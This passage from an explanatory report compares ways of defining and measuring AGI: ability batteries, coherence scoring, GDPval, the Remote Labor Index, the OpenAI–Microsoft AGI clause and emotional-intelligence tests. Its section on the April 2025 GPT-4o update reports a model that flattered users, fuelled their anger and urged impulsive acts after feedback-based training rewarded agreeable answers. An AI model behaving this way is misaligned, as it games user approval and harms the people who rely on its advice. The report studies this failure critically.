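For the second row, the three doubled scores contribute 2 × (9 + 10 + 10) = 58 and the other seven contribute 28. Dividing 86 by the new total weight of 13 gives 6.6 out of 10. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero makes the product zero, however good the other nine scores are.

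Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that a simple sum can hide a critical failure. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total. However, the engine comparison fits badly with an average, because an engine without a fuel pump doesn't run, even if its other parts are excellent.

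Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter rule for this reason. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0, *M*(*p*) is defined separately as the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50 when *p* is 1, 30 when *p* is 0 and 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati then averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that nobody has to choose one. The result equals the ordinary average if all the scores are the same and is lower if they differ.

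By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. (Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's starting score, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 57%.) GPT-5 still scores well above GPT-4, but is much further from 100% than before.

A score of zero in any area would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean require division by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, where the true value is 0%. The 16% has little meaning because it depends heavily on the size of the replacement. One thousandth of full marks would give about 31%, and one billionth would give about 8%. The final score of 24% is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% if the zero were kept.

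Small improvements in the weakest ability affect the coherence score far more. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% for storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its coherence score would be about 55%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%. Such a large increase would be justified if storage were the bottleneck for everything else, but the formula treats every ability as a potential bottleneck, including vision and hearing.

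Suppose a blind scholar scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on visual processing. Her ordinary average is 90%, but her coherence score is only about 38%, even though nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Some abilities are essential only for certain kinds of work, so a single zero shows that a system isn't general only if people also need that ability to be generally intelligent. Long-term memory is a much better candidate for such an ability than sight, because a person who couldn't store new memories would need constant help.

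The result also depends on the level at which the tester applies the rule. Within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 has full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what others know, half marks for induction, and none for inferring a rule from feedback. These add up to 70%, but Fourati calculates a weighted geometric mean of 19%. For visual processing, switching to the geometric mean lowers the score from 40% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But a tester can always divide an ability further until some part scores zero, so anyone using the strict rule needs to justify stopping at a particular level.

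Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 use unrelated scales, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within a year. The example of systems A and B provides a better argument, that a job may need every ability at once.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

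Neither the average nor the coherence measure shows how real adults would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree guarantees, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris proposed collecting adults' scores. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), criticizes earlier efforts, among which it cites the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people.

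Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties:

- Perception is taking in information from the senses, or from text.
- Generation is producing speech, text, movements or computer commands.
- Attention is focusing on what matters and noticing unexpected changes.
- Learning is gaining new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is keeping information over time, and also discarding what is out of date.
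- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.
- Problem solving combines other faculties to solve problems in a particular field.
- Social cognition combines them to understand other people and respond appropriately.

This list differs from the earlier one in ways that would affect a model's total. Mathematics and literacy have no headings of their own, and factual knowledge is one part of memory. On the earlier list, those three areas supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and it averaged 40% on the other seven abilities. Attention, metacognition and social cognition each count as a full faculty here, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues test them only as parts of other abilities or not at all. Speed is not on the list because it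 depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that no model can train on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Second, testers give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Third, they draw a profile that shows the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty.

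The people should be a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. In any specialised field, this sets a lower baseline than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use. In the Finnish example, a machine that beats few translators but nearly all other adults would rank very high against this sample. The advantage of this baseline is that the same people can take the whole battery, so the tester learns how abilities combine in one person.

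Few people are above average at everything, and this matters for the pass mark. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is correct for each faculty taken separately. But if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, though still well below half. Requiring a median score on every faculty is therefore a harder test than requiring a system to be as good as a typical person. Burnell and colleagues also say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

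The paper contains profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not yet exist. To help fill this gap, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited entrants to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and Google DeepMind scheduled the results for 1 June. A winning test would still need results from the human sample before it could be used to place a model on the scale.

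Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and customers use the parts together. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a task measures. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the task tests its ability to search rather than its memory. They would decide such cases task by task and give people the same tools as the machine. GPT-5's score of zero for storage might have been higher under this approach, since a built-in memory tool could count.

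### Do tests for people measure the same thing in machines?

All three frameworks use human performance as the standard, and the two batteries also borrow psychologists' categories. The tests behind those categories were developed to measure differences among people. A short test of memory for digits is useful because, among people, the result correlates with many other abilities that would take too long to test. If a machine's abilities are not correlated in the same way, we may learn much less from the same score.

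GPT-4 received full marks for holding and manipulating short pieces of text in working memory, but 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. In people, limits on working memory tend to limit reasoning too, which is one reason psychologists measure it. A language model can repeat a list easily because the list is still in its context window, so a good score is weak evidence of how it reasons.

GPT-4 also failed a task about recognising letters, such as naming the missing letter in "do_r", but got full marks for writing. Few adults would have both results. GPT-4 failed the letter task because language models do not receive text as letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which often contain several letters. The task tests an early step in learning to read when given to people, but it mainly tested the effects of this splitting when given to GPT-4.

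The theory behind the battery has critics even when it is applied to people. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to that debate but do not discuss it. A more basic difficulty is that factor analysis describes how scores vary across a human population. To show that the same ten abilities exist in machines, researchers would have to test many different models and see whether the scores fall into the same groups. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research by Ilić and Gignac that found strong links between many abilities of AI systems and the amount of computing used to train them. But that may only mean that larger models are better at most things, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 still both scored zero for memory storage.

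Jagged profiles also make a short battery riskier for machines than for people. Nobody tests whether a new lawyer can remember yesterday's meeting, because anyone without that ability would never have passed the law exams. A model can pass those exams without it. Testers therefore cannot safely infer a model's untested abilities from its tested ones, and they need a much longer battery to support the same conclusion.

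The researchers anticipated much of this criticism. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might lack construct validity for computers, and that researchers should check this before using them in an AGI benchmark. Burnell and colleagues say it is likely that some aspects of human cognition do not matter for artificial systems, and that machines have abilities their list does not cover. They would test each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that one odd task cannot decide the result. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the approach most directly, arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

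That defence works for some of the tasks. Remembering a user's grocery list until the next day is useful in itself, and a model that cannot do it lacks an ability that adults have, whether or not psychologists' theory of memory applies to machines. Other tasks are informative only if a machine's score on them predicts other performance. In the dual n-back test, for example, the subject watches a stream of images while listening to a stream of sounds and reports when either repeats an earlier item, which hardly anyone needs to do in daily life.

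Researchers would have to establish that link separately for machines. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complex dealings with people. They say these links still need evidence, and that a company should also test a system on the work it will do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict how many jobs AI will automate.

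## Economic value: OpenAI's definition, tests of paid work and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most", "work" and "autonomous" each have several reasonable readings, although governments' existing records of jobs and wages make this definition look easier to apply than one based on reasoning or memory. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

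### Four ways to count the same work

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 do desk work for $90,000 a year each and 60 do physical work for $45,000 each. An AI does 80% of the tasks in every desk job better than the people who hold those jobs, but none of the physical work. For simplicity, each task accounts for an equal share of its job's hours and pay.

| What to count | Calculation | The AI's share |
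|---|---|---|
| All work, by headcount | 40 × 0.8 / 100 | 32% |
| All work, by wages | $2.88 million / $6.3 million | 46% |
| Desk work only | 0.8 | 80% |
| Complete jobs | 0 / 100 | 0% |

If "most" means more than half, this AI passes by one count and fails by the other three. A better AI that did 87.5% of desk tasks would reach half of all wages, but even one that did every desk task perfectly would reach no more than 40% by headcount. Some survey questions avoid the ambiguity of "most" by setting a far higher bar, the automation of every job.

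Jobs can be at risk even though the last row shows zero. The AI cannot do any one of the 40 desk jobs alone, but if employers can pool the remaining tasks, eight people could do them (40 × 0.2) and the other 32 could be out of work. Often, though, tasks can't be separated this way. If the accountant who meets the client also has to know the accounts in detail, the employer may still need all 40 people.

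The charter does not limit "work" to desk work, but Fortune (2025) summarises OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Adding "cognitive" removes the 60 physical workers from the calculation, and "as well as" means that matching a human is enough. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. It is also unclear whether economically valuable work includes unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home, which is expensive to hire someone else to do.

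"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that finishes a task from full instructions, one that completes a project from a client's brief, or one that works out what a business needs and does it for months. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because a collection of narrow programs, each excellent at one occupation, might together outperform people at most work without any of them being general.

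### GDPval: professional tasks and blind grading

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's own test of paid work in *GDPval*. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and from each they picked the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

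This procedure excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so in the 100-worker economy GDPval would cover only the 40 desk workers. Even a model with a perfect score would be untested on part of their jobs, since up to 40% of an occupation's tasks may not be digital. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

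Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

For the published tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's product with the human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard it as a full substitute for human graders.

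The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the expert's or better. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", without explaining how this fits with the 47.6% figure. The charter's definition uses the word "most", so it matters whether the result is above or below half. The definition also requires systems to "outperform" people, so ties would not count.

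Lowering the pass mark changes the result much more. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%. When other experts reviewed a sample of its losses, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and judged 23% to be better than the human expert's version after all. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the human expert's. If these proportions hold for all its losses, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable (39% + 0.71 × 61%). So GPT-5 fails the "most" test if it has to match an experienced professional, but passes easily if it only has to produce work an employer could use.

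### Faster, cheaper or better

"Outperform" could also refer to speed or cost. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts and at about 1/474 of the cost. But someone has to check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time per task, if an expert tries the model once, as:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time an expert needs to review the result, *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and *w* is the model's win rate. On average, *R* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404. For GPT-5, the sum is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than the expert would need alone.

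| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

The oldest and weakest model is the fastest of the four, yet an expert who relied on it would finish later than one who ignored it. A model saves time only when its win rate passes about 28%, because below that the expert spends more time reviewing its work than it saves. The estimate somewhat understates the models' usefulness, since an expert may be able to repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also overstates their usefulness by leaving out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

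That cost could be large for an employer who skips the checking. About 3% of GPT-5's losing products were catastrophic, with errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, which is roughly one in 55 of all tasks. Using the work unread would save about $360 a task, so an average loss of $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving.

The score also depends on how much help the model gets. Adding instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The usual GDPval task therefore tests a fairly weak form of autonomy, in which someone else has already worked out what needs doing.

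The models in this table and Claude Opus 4.1 are all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what systems could do by late 2026. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's leading models were improving roughly linearly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it presented the model as the start of an AGI era but gave no GDPval score, even though GDPval is the closest thing it has to a test of its charter definition.

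### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on complete projects that clients might order from a freelancer. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork who agreed to provide samples of past work. The projects include animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs and small games. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and the product the freelancer delivered.

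The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and the median project 11.5. The median price was $200, though some projects cost more than $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private so that developers could not train models on them.

Three evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A second measure, "dollars earned", is the total that freelancers charged for those projects, though no client pays the AI. The fees for all 240 projects come to $143,991.

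| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus, the best agent, completed six projects. They were worth about $290 each, less than half the average for the set, so it earned only 1.2% of the money available. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned less. As with counting work by headcount or by wages, the order depends on the measure, although with so few successes a single project can also change it.

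Almost half the AI products were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Typical failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes, floor plans that did not match the client's sketch, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

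Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to get when nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators could reliably recognise a success. The researchers also checked every product the evaluators had marked as successful, which was a better safeguard.

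A pass rate this low also hides progress among the failures. To detect it, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare two AI attempts at the same project and say which was closer to completing it. By this measure, newer models were generally better than older ones, even though almost none of their work would have satisfied a client.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

Both tests included GPT-5, so the gap does not come only from testing different models. A stricter pass mark does not obviously explain it either. GDPval counts a product that is acceptable but slightly worse than the expert's as a loss, whereas the Remote Labor Index can pass such a product if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it.

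The kind of work explains much more. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included less writing, research and software, where models were already fairly good, and more design, video and three-dimensional work. For practical reasons, they also excluded some projects, such as back-end programming, which is hard to inspect on a web page. The two teams sampled different parts of the economy, and neither sample represents all of it.

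Length matters as well, because every part of a project has to work. On average, a Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project were made up of four GDPval tasks and GPT-5 had an independent 39% chance of success on each, it would complete the project 2.3% of the time (0.39⁴). That is close to its actual 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, though the match is partly luck, since the two tests contain different work. Within GDPval, too, win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks grew longer.

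The harness also differed. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it controlled a computer's screen. Better software might have raised both figures, but even the higher one would have had to rise about 23-fold to reach 39%.

The choice between these tests depends on how one reads "work" and "autonomous" in the charter's definition. GDPval fits better if one has in mind an employee whose manager explains each task, and the Remote Labor Index if one thinks of a contractor who takes a brief and returns with a finished product. Both tests leave out physical work and dealings with clients. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI scoring 100% on the Remote Labor Index might still be worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded.

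### How the Microsoft agreement defined AGI

Researchers can leave the charter's wording vague, but the parties to a contract have to specify when a right ends. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and provided computing in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. That access was to cover only technology developed before AGI.

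The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, but with "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. On a literal reading, a collection of narrow programs would no longer have been enough. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so it could end Microsoft's rights by applying a definition with no agreed test.

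Under a later agreement, reportedly from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an extra condition, on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work, though many people took it to mean that profit had replaced ability as the definition.

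On that description, a system that could do every job on Earth would not have counted as AGI if OpenAI could not make enough money from it. The size of the threshold came from a limit on investors' returns, not from any theory of intelligence. The condition was also less exact than it looks, because it concerned the "ability to generate" profits. OpenAI might have claimed to meet it based on a forecast, years before the money arrived. At the time of The Information's report, the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

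On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still have to make the declaration, and the published terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process. The Decoder objected that the companies had not given criteria for the panel or indicated who would sit on it.

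The new terms also reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* had noted this conflict of interest in the original deal. One term used a much simpler measure, the amount of computing. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, computing limits would apply, which anyone with access to the records can check.

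In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Under an amendment announced on 27 April, the payments no longer depend on that decision. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The percentage stays the same, at 20% according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

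| Terms | What would have counted as AGI | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | A similar test, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, with no published criteria for applying it | OpenAI, then a panel of experts |
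| April 2026 | Irrelevant to the revenue payments, which follow the calendar | Nobody |

If OpenAI had built a system that did 60% of all paid work better than people but earned little because rivals sold something similar, the effect on its agreement with Microsoft would have depended on the year. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI could have declared AGI and ended Microsoft's rights. Under the terms reported for 2023, it would have needed a convincing case that the system could produce $100 billion in profits. In late 2025, it would have had to persuade a panel that might have required the system to do physical work, or whole jobs, or neither. Since April 2026, the system would make no difference to the payments.

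Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, "as far as I can tell". The April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods, so some term that depends on AGI may survive in the unpublished contract. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. Still, after almost seven years with a definition of AGI in their contract, two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake chose to tie the revenue payments to a date instead. OpenAI's public emphasis was shifting around the same time. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from Altman that deal more with the present and less with the future than the 2018 charter did.

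### What an economic test tracks

The case for an economic test is that it measures consequences. Governments and workers want to know about AGI largely because of what it might do to jobs and incomes, and a machine could match people on every psychological test without affecting either. An economic test also avoids the dispute over whether a search tool or a long context window counts as memory, because the criterion is whether the client accepts the work, however it was done.

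Testing whether a machine can do paid work is different from testing whether it has changed the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval to test whether machines can do the work, because economic effects appear late. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or even decades to spread, as firms changed their procedures and governments changed their rules. A profit threshold measures an economic effect, so a company may pass it long after the technology first existed.

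Profits can also change while ability stays the same. If a rival releases an equally good system, competition may push prices down until neither company comes near $100 billion, though either might have reached it alone. A law allowing only licensed lawyers to give legal advice would end a system's earnings from that work, and repealing the law would restore them. A company could move closer to AGI under this definition by cutting its computing costs, without improving its model.

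Tests of ability have a milder form of the problem, because they weight work by wages. In the 100-worker economy, the AI did 46% of the work by wages. If competition from the AI pushes desk pay from $90,000 down to $60,000, its share falls to 38% ($1.92 million of $5.1 million). The AI is then further from doing "most" work, even though it does exactly the same tasks as before.

A tester can prevent this by fixing the list of tasks and their prices at the start, much as a price index follows the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The Remote Labor Index does this with its 240 projects and the fees that the freelancers reported. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cheapest combination of people and AI lowers the cost of the whole set:

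autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project) / (sum of the freelancers' fees)

Suppose the set has three projects with fees of $100, $300 and $600, and an AI can complete only the second. If the computing for that project costs $350, autoflation is zero, because the freelancer is cheaper. If the computing costs $50, the whole set costs $750 instead of $1,000, and autoflation is 25%. The automation rate is one project in three in both cases. Autoflation helps someone estimate what the work will cost, but only the automation rate isolates what the AI can do.

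Another weakness of a fixed list is that work changes. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who once did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators took over their jobs, but unlike the calculators, the workers could retrain for other work. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the same general skills as people, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. Overfitting is hard to rule out, because a developer could train a model heavily on the 23 kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index and raise its score without making it any better at learning a new trade. Chollet makes the same objection to measuring skill in general. To check for this, the tester would need to add new kinds of work as people started to do them, and then decide again how much each kind counts.

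## Social and emotional effects of general chatbots

Tests of paid work assess a finished product, and both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out dealings with clients. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some about deeply personal matters, and these conversations may change how they feel and behave. Testing how well a system reads emotions does not establish how it affects its users, because a system could read people very well and still leave them worse off, as a con artist does.

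### Emotional intelligence tests

Some narrow systems only recognise emotions. Their makers can score them on a benchmark such as the accuracy rate on photographs of faces, an example given in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*. For general chatbots, researchers have borrowed tests written for people. In one test of emotional awareness, the test-taker reads short scenes and writes how the characters would probably feel. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that GPT-4 scored 97 on this test, on which French men average 56 and French women 59.

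*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) extended the comparison to five tests and six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Test | What the test-taker does | People | Models |
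|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Picks the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Works out what someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks the two most helpful thoughts for handling an emotion at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Picks a response to an upset colleague or client | 45% | 75% |

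In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. Even the weakest model overall, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The human figures come from the studies that first validated the tests, with 112 to 200 participants each. Most were students or university staff, so experienced counsellors or managers would be a harder baseline.

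The models may have seen some of the questions in training, because the full lists for the first three tests are online. That probably does not explain the whole lead, since the models led by 30 points on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, compared with 18 to 26 points on the three public tests.

The source of the right answers matters more. Experts chose them for STEM, but for the other tests they come largely from psychological theories about which events cause which emotions, or which way of handling a conflict suits which circumstances. Those theories are very likely in a language model's training data. A high score therefore shows that the model's answers match what psychologists think people feel and ought to do. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions.

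The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. The two sets were equally difficult overall, with average scores of 62% and 63%, but some individual tests differed greatly. People scored 93% on the new STEM and 69% on the original, while on GEMOK-Blends they scored 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. Writing plausible questions about emotions turned out to be easier than writing questions that show who understands emotions.

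All five tests present a clear situation with a fixed list of answers. In a real conversation, people leave things out, contradict themselves and hint. A chatbot may also need to remember what somebody told it last week, and advice that suits an Australian student may not suit someone in another culture. Schlegel and colleagues accept these limits. They also point out that people often know the right response but are too tired or annoyed to give it, and suggest that a model would do its best every time. That assumes the model's makers have trained it to use what it knows for the user's benefit. A model could get full marks on GECo Regulation, where rumination and blaming others count as unhelpful, and still encourage an angry user to keep brooding.

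### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model with roughly that fault in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

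A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new rating and other changes together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had limited sycophancy.

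The update had gone through several checks before its release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
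| Hands-on trials by expert staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some found it slightly "off" |
| Test for sycophancy | | None in the launch process |

The most obvious missing measure is in the last row. A tester could ask a model to judge the same business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it, and count how often its verdict changes to match the user's opinion. This test would have taken little effort. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

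OpenAI also had no measure of what happened to users later. A person who gets warm approval for an angry resignation letter may press thumbs-up, send the letter, and regret sending it a week later. The A/B test would record only the thumbs-up. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time.

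Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert staff. OpenAI agrees that it was wrong, and has promised to block future launches if staff have the impression that something is off, even when the test results are good. But being right once does not show how reliable the staff's impressions are. They had mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. To learn whether their impressions predict harm, OpenAI would need to record them at every launch, including the ones that go well.

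### What three million conversations show

A month before the update, OpenAI and the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published two attempts to measure effects on users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) first looked at how people were already using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which holds spoken conversations. To protect privacy, they had a language model label more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody read the transcripts. The model used 25 sets of instructions called classifiers. One checked whether the chatbot had used a pet name such as "honey", and others checked for signs of loneliness or for users seeking support.

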